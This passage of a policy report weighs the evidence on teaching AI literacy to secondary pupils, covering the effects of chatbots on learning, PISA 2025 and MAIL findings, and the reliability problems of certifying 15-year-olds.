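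It is also unclear what kind of teaching produces this judgement. The consultants needed to understand the business problem to see that the answer was wrong, and a bookkeeper needs to understand accounts to notice that an agent has booked a loan as income. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market*, an OECD study of job advertisements, Green (2024) found that employers in the occupations most exposed to AI mostly wanted general abilities, with 72% of vacancies asking for at least one management skill and 67% for a skill in business processes. These findings suggest that good judgement and knowledge of the job are important, and pupils and workers can acquire both in many ways besides lessons about AI.

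On this evidence, most young people will probably work in places that use AI, many will use it themselves, and those who use it well will have some advantage when they apply for a job. That is a reasonable argument for teaching AI literacy, but it gives much less support to the claim in the agency's story that a 15-year-old without a certificate will be shut out of most jobs.

### What data would settle it

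The claim that most jobs will require safe AI use needs to be defined so that it can be tested. For example, most jobs could be said to require it if, in more than half of all hires in a year, the employer would have rejected an otherwise suitable applicant who lacked the skill. Researchers could then ask employers about the last person they hired, which is more reliable than asking which skills they consider important. They should also ask whether the employer would have trained an applicant who lacked the skill instead of rejecting them.

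Job advertisements could show the trend if analysts counted specialist AI skills separately from ordinary AI use and published the results by country and occupation. Surveys would need to record how often workers use AI, whether their employers expect it, and what happens when they refuse. These questions would help separate workers who try a chatbot once a month out of curiosity from those who can't do their jobs without one.

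The strongest test would be a field experiment with real vacancies. Researchers would send matched applications from fictitious school-leavers, some listing an AI certificate, some listing another certificate that takes similar effort, and some listing neither. The second group is needed because employers may like any applicant who has done something extra. The vacancies should include jobs in shops, care homes and building firms as well as offices. If applicants without the AI certificate received almost as many interview invitations as those with it, employers would not be treating it as a requirement, although they might still test for the skill at the interview.

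## Can schools teach AI literacy without harming other learning?

Schools can teach pupils what AI is, how it works and when to trust it. They can also have pupils use AI to learn something else, such as algebra. A school can do either without the other, but debates about AI in schools often treat them as one activity. *Thematic Working Group 5* (Webb, Bower and colleagues, 2026), a chapter by an international group of education researchers, draws the same distinction but counts both as AI literacy. The AILit Framework also includes both.

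Lessons about AI can harm other learning mainly by taking up time. Lessons that use AI can also harm it by letting pupils skip the thinking they were meant to practise.

### Do lessons about AI change what pupils know and do?

For years, researchers mostly described AI lessons without testing them. *AI literacy in K-12* (Casal-Otero et al., 2023) reviewed 179 publications from around the world and found hardly any projects that checked whether pupils understood AI concepts afterwards.

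Where researchers measured results, they often asked pupils to rate themselves. *Creation and Evaluation of a Pretertiary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Curriculum* (Chiu et al., 2022) tested a course in Hong Kong secondary schools with 335 pupils and eight teachers. After the course, pupils felt more competent and more positive about learning about AI. But pupils who feel competent may still be easy to mislead, and comparing answers before and after a course can't separate its effect from what pupils pick up elsewhere. Averaging such ratings with test scores into a single effect size for AI literacy lessons would hide the difference between how competent pupils feel and how well they perform.

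*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria that randomly assigned pupils in their first year of senior secondary school to a six-week after-school programme or a control group. Participants practised English using Microsoft Copilot, with guidance from teachers. On a final test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, they scored 0.31 standard deviations above the control group, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations.

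The control group had no after-school sessions, so some of the gain may come from extra teaching rather than AI. The programme also took no time from other lessons, which makes it a poor test of whether AI literacy displaces other learning. It does show that pupils can improve their English in a programme built around a chatbot.

Behaviour seems harder to change than knowledge. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru had high-school students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. Overall, the students followed 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

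That was one text, and a term of lessons with practice and feedback might work better. Still, the result counts against the idea that pupils will check AI once they know it can be wrong. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that 83% of 15-year-olds in OECD countries already think people should check information against other reliable sources before accepting it. Yet UOC's *Only 10% of students always verify information from generative AI* reports that in a survey of 3,700 pupils in Catalonia, only one in ten said they always check a chatbot's answers. The gap is large, although the two surveys cover different pupils and "always" is a strict standard.

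In PISA 2025, about six in ten pupils said they had been asked in class to judge the quality of AI-generated information, and eight in ten said they had done this with information found online, according to OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Pupils who had done the AI exercise and regularly used AI to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than pupils who rarely or never used AI for learning.

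The OECD presents this as a sign of the potential of AI literacy lessons, but a note to the same analysis weakens that interpretation considerably. Once the OECD accounts for pupils' and schools' social background, the link between judging AI-generated content and science scores disappears on average, while the link for judging online information in general remains. Perhaps well-off schools are more likely to offer AI exercises and their pupils would have scored well anyway. General practice in checking sources may also help pupils more than an exercise confined to AI. PISA can't show which explanation is right, and a science test is in any case an indirect measure of what an AI lesson achieved.

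The final AILit Framework came out in June 2026, so nobody can yet know how well teaching based on it works over a full school year in the EU. The consultation on the draft collected opinions, not pupils' results. Webb and colleagues, who list the draft among the resources available to teachers, describe the evidence on how best to develop AI literacy as "still equivocal" and call for research that follows pupils over time.

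### What happens when pupils learn with AI

There is more evidence on this question, and it is more worrying. In the clearest experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues followed nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school through four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed the topic, pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. A second group had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and was set up not to give away the answer.

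| Help during practice | Practice score compared with notes and textbook | Exam score compared with notes and textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the solution and did not notice that they had learned less. The version with hints prevented the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook, although they had scored more than twice as high in practice.

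Pupils took the exams straight after practice, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered months later. GPT-4 also made many mistakes on these problems that current models would rarely make. Better models remove one possible cause of the harm, but they make it easier to copy an answer without thinking.

Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* mentions that similar research in Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands had comparable results. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* says that general-purpose tools may improve pupils' written work without raising their exam results, and that tools designed for teaching do better.

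#### Why better work can go with less learning

A mark for homework done with AI measures what the pupil and the tool can do together, while an exam measures what the pupil can do alone. Homework and exam marks can move in opposite directions because much of learning comes from effort that doesn't show in the finished work.

A pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 on her own has to remember that she can subtract 5 from both sides. If she divides by 3 first and forgets to divide the 5, she gets a wrong answer, and finding the mistake teaches her something about equations. With a chatbot, she gets x = 5 and a clear explanation. She can follow the explanation without being able to reproduce it, but it makes her feel that she has understood, so she has less reason to practise.

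Schleicher calls the useful kind of effort "productive struggle". AI should be a "scaffold, not a crutch", he said in The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Webb and colleagues similarly advise teachers that pupils may learn more deeply if they struggle with a problem on their own before using AI. Several Create with AI tasks, such as the class debate, already follow this order.

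Pupils need to know maths to judge a chatbot's maths, so a school that let AI replace practice would also weaken AI literacy. For some skills, unaided performance may no longer matter much, since pupils will have AI for the rest of their lives, just as they have calculators.

#### *Friend or foe?* and its use of PISA

*Friend or foe?*, the European Commission's September 2026 review of research on generative AI in education, concludes mainly that results depend on how pupils use the technology. In experiments, pupils who worked constructively with AI and added their own understanding learned more, while those who took its output at face value learned less.

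According to the European Commission's summary, *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026), the review also found that better performance with AI does not necessarily mean better learning, and that educational tools generally work better than general-purpose ones. It raises concerns that pupils may hand over to AI the tasks they need to do to develop knowledge and critical thinking. It also calls for large, representative studies that follow pupils in European schools over time, which means the Commission accepts that the long-term effects are unknown.

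The review goes too far when it describes the result about constructive and mechanical use as "confirmed" by PISA 2025. PISA is a survey, so although its results are compatible with those of the experiments, they can't confirm that one way of using AI causes more learning than another.

#### What PISA 2025 found about AI use

Regular use is common but far from universal. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of pupils in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Another 14% never or almost never use them for any of the schoolwork purposes in the survey. The relation to science scores varies with the purpose and the country:

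| Use of AI | Science score |
|---|---|
| Summarising texts, first research on a topic or drafting, OECD average | About 20 points lower than pupils who don't use AI for this |
| "To help me learn", once or twice a week, OECD average | Similar to non-users |
| "To help me learn", almost daily or only occasionally, OECD average | Lower than non-users |
| Regular drafting of written work, Canada and New Zealand | 29 and 36 points lower |
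| Weekly or daily drafting of written work, Macao and Thailand | 21 and 24 points higher than classmates |

Schleicher equates 20 points with about a year of schooling. This describes the size of the gap between two groups, and does not mean that using a chatbot sets a pupil back a year. Schleicher points out that pupils who already struggle may turn to AI more often. PISA tests each pupil only once, so it can't show who was struggling before chatbots were available.

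Family background is a less likely explanation for the gap. Pupils who often use AI for schoolwork tend to come from more advantaged families than those who never do. Advantaged pupils usually score higher, so background should raise the frequent users' scores and may even hide part of the gap.

The exceptions suggest that context matters too. Korea and Singapore score well and have large national policies for digital learning. Japan and Estonia also score well, though their pupils use AI less for schoolwork. Countries can evidently do well whether their pupils use AI for schoolwork a lot or a little. Across all the education systems, AI use accounts for only about 16% of the variation in average science scores.

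#### Gerlich and critical thinking

To support its concern about critical thinking, the framework also cites *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom aged 17 and over. Those who used AI tools more showed less critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68. Gerlich explains this by cognitive offloading, which means leaving mental work to a tool. People who used AI more also offloaded more (0.72), and those who offloaded more showed less critical thinking (−0.75).

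A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together. These are very strong correlations for a survey of this kind, but they don't show which came first. Heavy AI use may weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike careful thinking may also be keener to let AI do it for them. Age and education could influence both, since younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower. A statistical model that puts offloading between AI use and critical thinking doesn't establish the direction, because the researcher has to assume it before fitting the model.

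Gerlich also collected the answers in one questionnaire at one time. When people describe their own habits on similar scales, their general self-image can push the answers in the same direction and make a correlation look stronger than it is. Because nobody under 17 took part, we can learn little from the study about a 13-year-old who is still learning to weigh evidence. The Turkish experiment supports the framework's warning much better, although it measured maths and not critical thinking.

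### What AI lessons could take from other subjects

About a third of 15-year-olds in the EU underachieved in mathematics and reading in PISA 2025, and about a quarter in science. The Brussels Times' *EU faces uphill struggle as one in three teens underachieves in school* (2026) reports that the EU is moving further from its goal of bringing each share below 15% by 2030. Underachievers score below Level 2, the minimum the OECD thinks every pupil should reach. In science, pupils at Level 2 can read evidence and judge simple claims and sources, which is close to what pupils do with AI outputs in Engage 3.

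Reading scores have fallen the most, by 28 points across OECD countries since 2015. The losses are large in tasks that require pupils to evaluate information or combine several pieces of evidence. In 2025, pupils read quickly but answered wrongly in 9% of instances, almost double the share in 2018. A pupil who rushes through a text will probably do the same with a chatbot's answer.

The decline began well before chatbots appeared, so they can't be its main cause. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, an international reading test of mostly 9- and 10-year-olds, and finds that younger children's results foreshadowed most of the fall. But the decline affects what AI lessons can achieve. Countries where reading fell most also tended to lose more in maths and science, because pupils need language to learn anything else. Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, argues in the Estonian Ministry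 of Education and Research's *PISA 2025* that AI makes understanding texts and connecting information from different sources even more important.

This partly supports those who want basic skills first. Weak readers can still take part in much of the framework, such as directing a classmate who plays a robot or explaining when a person should override a self-driving car. But checking one text against another will stay hard for them until they read better.

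Because school time is short, the framework proposes teaching AI literacy inside existing subjects. If each of the 57 classroom tasks lasted 45 minutes, all of them would take about 43 hours. One task for each of the 19 competences would take about 14 hours, or less than five hours a year over three years. A separate weekly 45-minute lesson would take about 27 hours in a 36-week school year.

Some of this time still goes to the subject. When pupils check AI-generated interpretations of a historical event against sources, they also practise history and reading. When they compare a chatbot's solution with the method from class, they review that method. Sorting rubbish with a "robot" is harder to fit into geography or biology without giving up something else. A school worried about basic skills could start with tasks that also teach the subject and leave most of the others for later.

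On this evidence, a few hours a year of lessons about AI, taught through texts and problems pupils would meet anyway, are unlikely to do noticeable harm. Regular use of general-purpose chatbots for tasks pupils are still learning to do is much riskier. No study has measured what pupils lose when AI lessons replace something else, so the first judgement rests on how little time the lessons take.

### Whether teachers and schools are ready

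Careful lessons need teachers who know both their subject and AI. TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, last asked about AI use in 2024. Across the EU, 32% of lower secondary teachers had used AI, according to Euronews (2025), but only 14% had in France. Euronews puts the OECD average at 36%, while Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* puts it at 41%, perhaps because they average different groups of countries. These figures are two years old, and more teachers probably use AI now.

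Teachers who use AI may not be able to teach about it. OECD's *Teaching for today's world* shows that they mostly use it to learn about or summarise a topic (68%) or to plan lessons and activities (64%). A teacher can do both without being able to explain why a recommendation system narrows what pupils see. Training is a better sign of readiness, but only 29.7% of EU teachers in TALIS had taken part in any training on AI for teaching and learning. Teachers also worry about AI, and seven in ten think it makes plagiarism and cheating easier (OECD, 2025).

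School principals have become less confident since 2022 that their schools can use digital technology well for teaching. In PISA 2025, about four in ten pupils attended schools whose principals said a lack of teachers hindered lessons. These schools will find it hard to release staff for training in anything new.

Access is also unequal within countries. Disadvantaged pupils are less likely to report having had lessons in judging AI-generated information, and their schools are less well prepared for digital learning. The share of pupils who have had such lessons ranges from 31% to more than 80% across education systems. According to the Commission's summary of a 2026 report by Eurydice, the European network that compares education systems, nearly two-thirds of the systems covered now address AI in national strategies or guidance. But a national strategy doesn't guarantee that every school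 has a trained teacher, and the same report finds uneven access to advanced AI tools.

Schools with many weak readers face a difficult choice. Postponing AI lessons until reading improves may leave their pupils further behind others in AI literacy, but teaching AI with untrained staff and general-purpose chatbots may harm the learning of pupils who already struggle. Lessons without AI tools avoid the second risk and need no new equipment, though teachers would still need training.

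### The trial that would settle it

Schleicher notes that few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine without clinical trials, yet schools adopt new technology with far less scrutiny. In the same text, he recommends the AILit Framework as a good starting point. By his own standard, lessons based on the framework need testing before schools adopt them widely.

A useful trial would randomly assign whole schools to four groups, because pupils in the same school would share what they learned. The first group would teach a year of lessons based on the framework, without using AI tools. The second would teach the same competences but let pupils use AI in some tasks. The third would spend the same number of hours on reading and checking sources, with no mention of AI, and the fourth would keep its usual timetable. Teachers in the first three groups should get the same amount of training,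 and all schools should record which lessons they shortened or dropped.

At the end of the year and again a year later, pupils would take tests in reading, maths and science without AI. They would also solve problems with a chatbot whose suggestions are sometimes wrong, as Puppart and Aru's students did. Researchers could then count how often pupils accept wrong suggestions and reject correct ones, since asking pupils how confident they feel would not be enough.

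The trial would have to be large, because even a small loss matters when it affects every pupil. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations (about 10 PISA points, or half a year of learning by Schleicher's conversion), researchers would need about 110 schools in each of the four groups, or 440 in all. This assumes that they test 50 pupils per school, that a fifth of the variation in scores lies between schools, and that earlier test results explain 70% of the differences between schools and half of those within them. In Germany or the Netherlands, where at least half of the variation lies between schools, they would need more than twice as many schools. Detecting a loss half as large would take four times as many.

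A trial with 440 schools would be feasible if it were spread over several countries. If the first group became better at judging AI and did no worse on the other tests than pupils following the usual timetable, schools could adopt such lessons with some confidence. If only the second group fell behind in maths or reading, the AI tools would be the likely cause. If the third group judged AI outputs as well as the first, schools could improve that part of AI literacy by teaching pupils to read and check sources, without adding lessons on AI.

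## Can AI literacy be measured and certified at 15?

A survey and a certificate can use the same tasks but need different evidence. PISA tests a sample of 15-year-olds in each country to describe the whole age group. If luck raises one pupil's score and lowers another's, the errors largely cancel out in the national average. A certificate reports one pupil's result, where errors can't be averaged out, so that result has to be right often enough for the pupil, a parent or an employer to rely on it.

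### What PISA will test in 2029

The most detailed plan for testing AI literacy at this age is MAIL, the extra assessment in PISA 2029. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, the first draft of its design, define MAIL as the competences people need to engage "effectively, ethically and responsibly" with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. There are five:

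| MAIL competence | Suggested share of test time | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse and evaluate | 25% | Look up who wrote a claim and who paid for the work |
| Create | 25% | Edit a picture for a particular audience |
| Reflect and act ethically and responsibly | Part of the other 50% | Choose the situations in which to use a chatbot |
| Access and use | Part of the other 50% | Change an account's privacy settings |
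| Participate and collaborate | Part of the other 50% | Advise a relative on which uses of AI are risky |

Pupils will spend an hour on tasks and then fill in a short survey, according to Piacentini (2025) in *Shaping Future Success*. Some tasks are multiple-choice or short written questions. Others use a simulated computer desktop with a chat tool and a browser. The OECD wants these longer tasks because pupils who pick an answer from a list may not do the same thing in real life.

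In the sample task, the pupil plays a journalist whose manager sends a link to a trending news story and asks whether the newspaper has enough evidence to publish it. The pupil reads the story and searches in new tabs, probably within a closed imitation of the internet where pages differ in author, purpose and quality. The pupil then replies that the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, links to at least one source and gives the information that supports the judgement. In a follow-up task, the pupil could make a social media post with a simulated AI system.

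This is close to Engage 3, which covers accepting, revising or rejecting AI outputs. The closed environment also makes the task fairer, because every pupil can find the same pages and nobody can ask an outside chatbot for the answer.

The AILit Framework influenced MAIL's AI content. MAIL covers media of all kinds, while the framework goes further into how AI systems work and how people use them outside the media. Piacentini writes that getting pupils to think more deeply about training data and design decisions is "harder to capture on a large-scale assessment" and beyond MAIL's scope. MAIL therefore leaves out Shape 3, on designing systems with attention to data, and most of Shapes 2 and 4. It covers more of Shape 1, since it expects pupils to ask who benefits from a message. The MAIL draft does mention reflecting on training data and developers' choices, but none of its sample tasks tests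 this.

MAIL's results will also come too late for the start of the certificate pilot. ACER, the Australian Council for Educational Research, will run PISA 2029 in more than 90 countries and economies. The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy* gives 2028 for the field trial and 2029 for the main survey. If the OECD keeps to the pace of PISA 2025, results will follow in 2030 or 2031. When the pilot starts, the Commission can borrow MAIL's ideas for tasks, but it won't know by then how well they worked.

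A second survey, the international computer and information literacy study ICILS, could help slightly sooner. It will include AI tasks for 13- and 14-year-olds in 2028. The Commission pays about 75% of the international costs for EU countries, according to the study's organiser, IEA (2025). Like PISA, ICILS compares school systems and does not report results for individual pupils.

### Self-ratings and tests

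Most existing measures of AI literacy are self-ratings. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, 13 of them self-ratings and three performance tests. Three of the 16 were for secondary pupils, and only one of those, a set of 20 multiple-choice questions for middle schools called AI-CI, had right and wrong answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports on a newer test of 25 multiple-choice questions, whose developers tried it on 2,390 pupils in grades 7 to 9.

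A certificate based on self-ratings would mostly reward confidence, because self-ratings barely predict test results. Verí combined three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test, and found an average correlation of only 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero. All three studies come from one research programme and cover German-speaking adults, so the figure for pupils could differ. In a study of 288 teachers, correlations between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test were still weak, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24.

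Performance tests are a better starting point, but the existing ones mostly test knowledge. A pupil may know that chatbots invent facts and still miss an invented fact. There is some evidence that knowledge carries over to practice. Scores on GLAT, a 20-question test for university students, predicted 83 people's performance on tasks with generative AI better than their own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did.

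The most useful evidence on this age group is *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a study of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. The researchers gave pupils six science problems, a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each problem. They did not tell pupils that half of the prompts left out important information. They recorded whether pupils used the suggested prompt, whether they judged the chatbot's reply correctly and whether they asked a follow-up question.

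Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did or how good their final answers were. A two-hour workshop, held two days earlier for some classes, made more difference. Pupils who attended it accepted 51.5% of the poor requests, compared with 66.7% for pupils in other classes. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other classes. The researchers could not assign pupils to the workshop at random, and some who attended it missed the test, so the workshop may not explain the whole difference.

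The study shows that a school can observe how pupils handle a chatbot in a 90-minute session. However, each pupil saw only three poor requests, which is enough to compare two groups but far too few to decide whether a particular pupil deserves a certificate.

Self-reports can sometimes predict performance. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking about AI whose scores predicted how accurately people judged claims in a fact-checking task. But pupils who want a certificate would have something to gain by exaggerating, unlike the people who took that questionnaire.

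### Why "responsible" is hard to grade

This problem is worst for the framework's attitudes, such as "responsible", which is part of most of the 19 competences. MAIL measures attitudes in a questionnaire, separately from its test of what pupils can do. That works in PISA, where pupils lose nothing by answering honestly.

Pupils would soon learn which answers earned them a certificate, and nearly all 15-year-olds would say that they check a chatbot's medical advice. Observing them is better, but a pupil who checks every claim in front of an examiner may check nothing at home. A supervised task measures whether pupils can act responsibly, which isn't enough to justify a grade for attitude, because that grade would imply that they usually do.

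Markers would also disagree about the qualities the framework lists. One teacher may regard a pupil who refuses to use a chatbot as "responsible", while another may mark the same pupil down for not being "adaptable".

Grading particular actions would be fairer. For example, a task could give pupils a classmate's home address that the chatbot does not need, and the marker could check whether they shared it with the chatbot. The certificate could then state that the pupil protected personal data during the task, without judging the pupil's character.

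### The pupil near the pass mark

Luck affects scores even on a good test. A pupil may be tired, or the questions may happen to cover what she revised the night before. Test developers describe the effect of luck with a figure called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pupils. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 60, a reliability of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of pupils score within 10 points of the average. The standard error is then 10 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 4.5 points. This is the typical gap between a pupil's score on the day and her true score, the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the test.

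A pupil with a true score of 62 should pass, but she fails if measurement error lowers her score by more than 2 points, which is less than half a standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens 33% of the time. A classmate with a true score of 58, who should fail, has the same 33% chance of passing.

The table applies the same calculation to reliabilities reported for existing tests. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) gives the reliability of the ten-question test, which more than 1.8 million vocational students took. Verí gives the figures for GLAT and for AICOS-S, a 12-question test for adults. The last column assumes a pass mark at the average score.

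| Test | Reliability | Standard error, in points | Pupil 2 points above the pass mark fails | Share of all pupils with the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions, vocational students | 0.63 | 6.1 | 37% | 21% |
| AICOS-S | 0.71 | 5.4 | 36% | 18% |
| GLAT | 0.80 | 4.5 | 33% | 15% |
| Invented longer test | 0.90 | 3.2 | 26% | 10% |

The ten-question test is good enough to study schools across a whole country, as intended. In a survey of 5,000 pupils, a standard error of 4.5 points for each pupil adds less than 0.1 points of error to the average. If the same test decided who gets a certificate, about one pupil in five could get the wrong result.

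A longer test is more reliable, but reliability rises slowly with length. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 would take 2.25 times as many questions of the same quality. A one-hour test would then last two and a quarter hours, and the pupil with a true score of 62 would still fail about one time in four.

Resits help her more, since she would fail both attempts only about 11% of the time. But the classmate with a true score of 58 would then have a 55% chance of passing at least once. The Commission would have to decide which mistake is worse. If the certificate is meant to encourage pupils, failing someone who deserves to pass is arguably worse, though an employer who trusts the certificate might think it worse to pass someone who doesn't.

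Realistic tasks tend to make the problem worse, because each takes a long time and only a few fit in an hour. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's performance on one practical task only weakly predicted their performance on the next. For example, a pupil who normally catches two out of three false claims would catch one or none of the three in the chatbot's travel guide about a quarter of the time.

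Somebody also has to choose the pass mark. In the common Angoff method, judges estimate, for each question, the chance that a pupil who only just deserves to pass would answer it correctly, and the sum of these estimates is the pass mark. On a 40-question test, judges who expect such a pupil to get 60% right would set the mark at 24, and judges who expect 70% would set it at 28. Panels in two countries could easily differ by that much, particularly because the framework sets no standard for 15-year-olds.

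### When AI can do the task

A pupil may also pass because an AI system did the work. Checking a travel guide is a good exercise, but a pupil with a phone could paste the text into a chatbot and ask which claims are false, and the mark would then mostly measure the chatbot's ability.

Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of AI use for employers, define a task's "AI floor" as the chance of passing it with almost no effort or skill, for instance by sending back the AI's reply unread. If that chance is one half, it takes three such tasks to provide as much information about a borderline candidate as one task that can't be passed this way.

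After about 700 simulated attempts, the developers concluded that many familiar ways of making a task hard no longer stop a current AI model. Careful design can still keep copying from succeeding. In their grading trials, only one of 155 simulated candidates who simply copied the AI's answer reached the passing standard. These are the developers' own results, and the tasks came from adult work, so schools would have to repeat the testing with tasks for 15-year-olds. Testing each task also takes many attempts. If the AI fails a task five times out of five, the developers can be confident only that copying works less than 45% of the time. To show that it works less than 10% of the time, they need 29 failures in a row.

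Keeping AI out of the test is simpler but would leave out much of Create with AI, where pupils direct the tools themselves. If the test used a live chatbot, all pupils would need the same version, and Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new test whose tasks need checking again. Even a fixed version can answer the same request differently, so some pupils would get a mistake that is easier to spot. Simulated AI, as in MAIL, avoids this but is somewhat less realistic.

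### New tasks and other languages

Some tasks will quickly become outdated. In one that MAIL may use, pupils decide whether images are AI-generated and explain why. But research that Lintner cites found that people can't tell deepfakes from real recordings, though they feel confident that they can. As the fakes improve further, more of the correct answers will be lucky guesses. A task in which pupils trace where a picture first appeared should stay useful for longer.

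Test developers who replace old tasks must keep the certificate equally hard to earn. They usually do this by repeating some tasks from one year to the next and comparing how pupils do on them. The repeated tasks have to stay secret, but teachers will want to see as many real examples as possible.

Translated questions need their own checks. Lintner found that researchers had not tested any of the 16 scales for whether they work equally well across cultures, or for measurement error, which matters most near a pass mark. To check a translated question, researchers compare pupils who took the test in different languages but got the same overall score. If Greek-speaking pupils keep missing a question that equally strong Dutch-speaking pupils answer correctly, the translation may be at fault, or the example may be familiar only in the Netherlands. This check takes a few hundred pupils in each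 language, which a small pilot may not have. A live chatbot could add to the unfairness, since its answers may be better in some languages than in others.

School systems also differ in whether pupils practise with a simulated browser in class. Pupils who have done so will find the test easier than pupils who judge sources equally well but have not practised, so all pupils should be able to try the software beforehand.

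Certificates also put more pressure on teaching than surveys do. A teacher gains little from coaching a class for PISA, because the OECD tests only a sample of pupils and publishes no individual results. With a certificate, parents may ask why their child failed. Coaching can be useful when pupils practise checking sources, as the framework intends. It becomes a problem when they learn the test's format instead, for example if every text contains three false claims and pupils learn to stop looking after the third.

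### Portfolios, supervision and low stakes

Supporters of a certificate can answer several of these objections. A portfolio, in which pupils collect work over a year, shows more than a one-hour assessment can and suits Shape AI best. *Analyzing Middle School Students' Dialogue and Behaviors during Collaborative AI Chatbot Development* (Zhang, 2026) describes American pupils who built science chatbots in pairs. The researchers scored each chatbot against set criteria and gave pupils a 15-question knowledge test. But the chatbot score measures the pair's joint work, and a certificate needs to show what each pupil can do.

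Pupils might also have AI make the whole portfolio, but a short conversation about the work would help to reveal this. Peh and colleagues recommend questioning people about their own work with the AI switched off, and cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had handed in. At five minutes per pupil, a class of 25 would take a teacher about two hours.

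Supervised tasks on school computers largely prevent copying, and PISA already uses them. These tasks need enough computers, staff and rooms, which schools in poorer areas may find harder to provide.

The third answer is to keep the stakes low. If no school place or job depends on the certificate, pupils have little reason to cheat and a wrong result does less harm. But low stakes also make the certificate less useful to employers, and some pupils will make less effort. The Commission could lower the stakes further by reporting a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a pass or fail. This would remove the arbitrary pass mark of 60 points, but each part of the profile would be based on fewer questions and so be less reliable than the total score.

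### What existing certificates show

France already certifies pupils' digital skills at the end of lower secondary school, when most are 14 or 15. The French education ministry made the certification compulsory and modelled its list of skills on DigComp. Pupils take the test on Pix, an online platform. Collège Gouberville, a school in Normandy, asks its pupils to reach at least level 1 in five of the 16 competences.

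According to a guide by Belin (2024), the test adapts to each pupil's answers; a supervisor watches, and a browser extension blocks some websites. For pupils in their last year of upper secondary school, the score goes automatically to Parcoursup, the national system for university applications.

Pix shows that a country can run a supervised digital test for a whole year group. Most pupils should be well above the low threshold, so few are likely to fail by bad luck, but a pass is also little guide to a pupil's ability. None of this shows whether the certificate makes pupils better at handling technology.

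ICDL, an international provider once known for the European Computer Driving Licence, offers a module called AI Essentials that combines online lessons with a test. The module covers how AI works, its risks, and how to write prompts and judge the results. ICDL says such certificates are increasingly valued in education and at work, but it has a commercial interest in that claim and offers no data on what happens to people who earn one.

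The Commission's own record is less encouraging. In April 2023, its paper *The European Digital Skills Certificate* promised a certificate based on DigComp in 2024, after a pilot and a feasibility study. In November 2024, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital skills certifications* reported that member states were not ready for the certificate and that introducing it would take substantial effort. CEPIS's *EU Study Highlights Challenges for a European Digital Skills Certificate* adds that there was too little demand from employers, educational institutions and training providers.

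That certificate was for people of all ages, and AI literacy may attract more interest now. According to the Joint Research Centre's *European Digital Skills Certificate (EDSC) Feasibility Study*, the people consulted preferred an EU quality label for existing certificates to a new European one. The Commission could create such a label for AI literacy by setting conditions and approving national certificates that meet them. A country like France could then add AI tasks to a test its schools already run. Countries without such a test would have to build one or go without.

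### What the pilot would have to publish

A pass rate and a survey of satisfied teachers would not answer the doubts about measurement. The organisers would need to publish at least the following:

- which competences the test covers, which it leaves out, and whether attitudes count towards the result
- how the judges chose the pass mark, and how far they disagreed
- the standard error near the pass mark, and an estimate of how many pupils got the wrong result
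- how often two markers, working separately, gave the same written or practical answer the same mark
- how often current AI models pass each task without a pupil's help
- whether equally able pupils did equally well in different languages, types of school and social groups
- whether pupils who passed were better at catching an AI system's mistakes several months later, in an ordinary lesson where nobody had told them to look for any.

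Some of this would be cheap to find out. The organisers could give a few hundred pupils two versions of the test a few weeks apart and count how many passed one and failed the other. With a reliability of 0.80 and a pass mark at the average, about one pupil in five would get different results. The check several months later would cost more, because researchers would have to return to the schools and include pupils who had failed or never taken the test. But it is the only item on the list that would show whether the certificate predicts how pupils use AI when no certificate is at stake.
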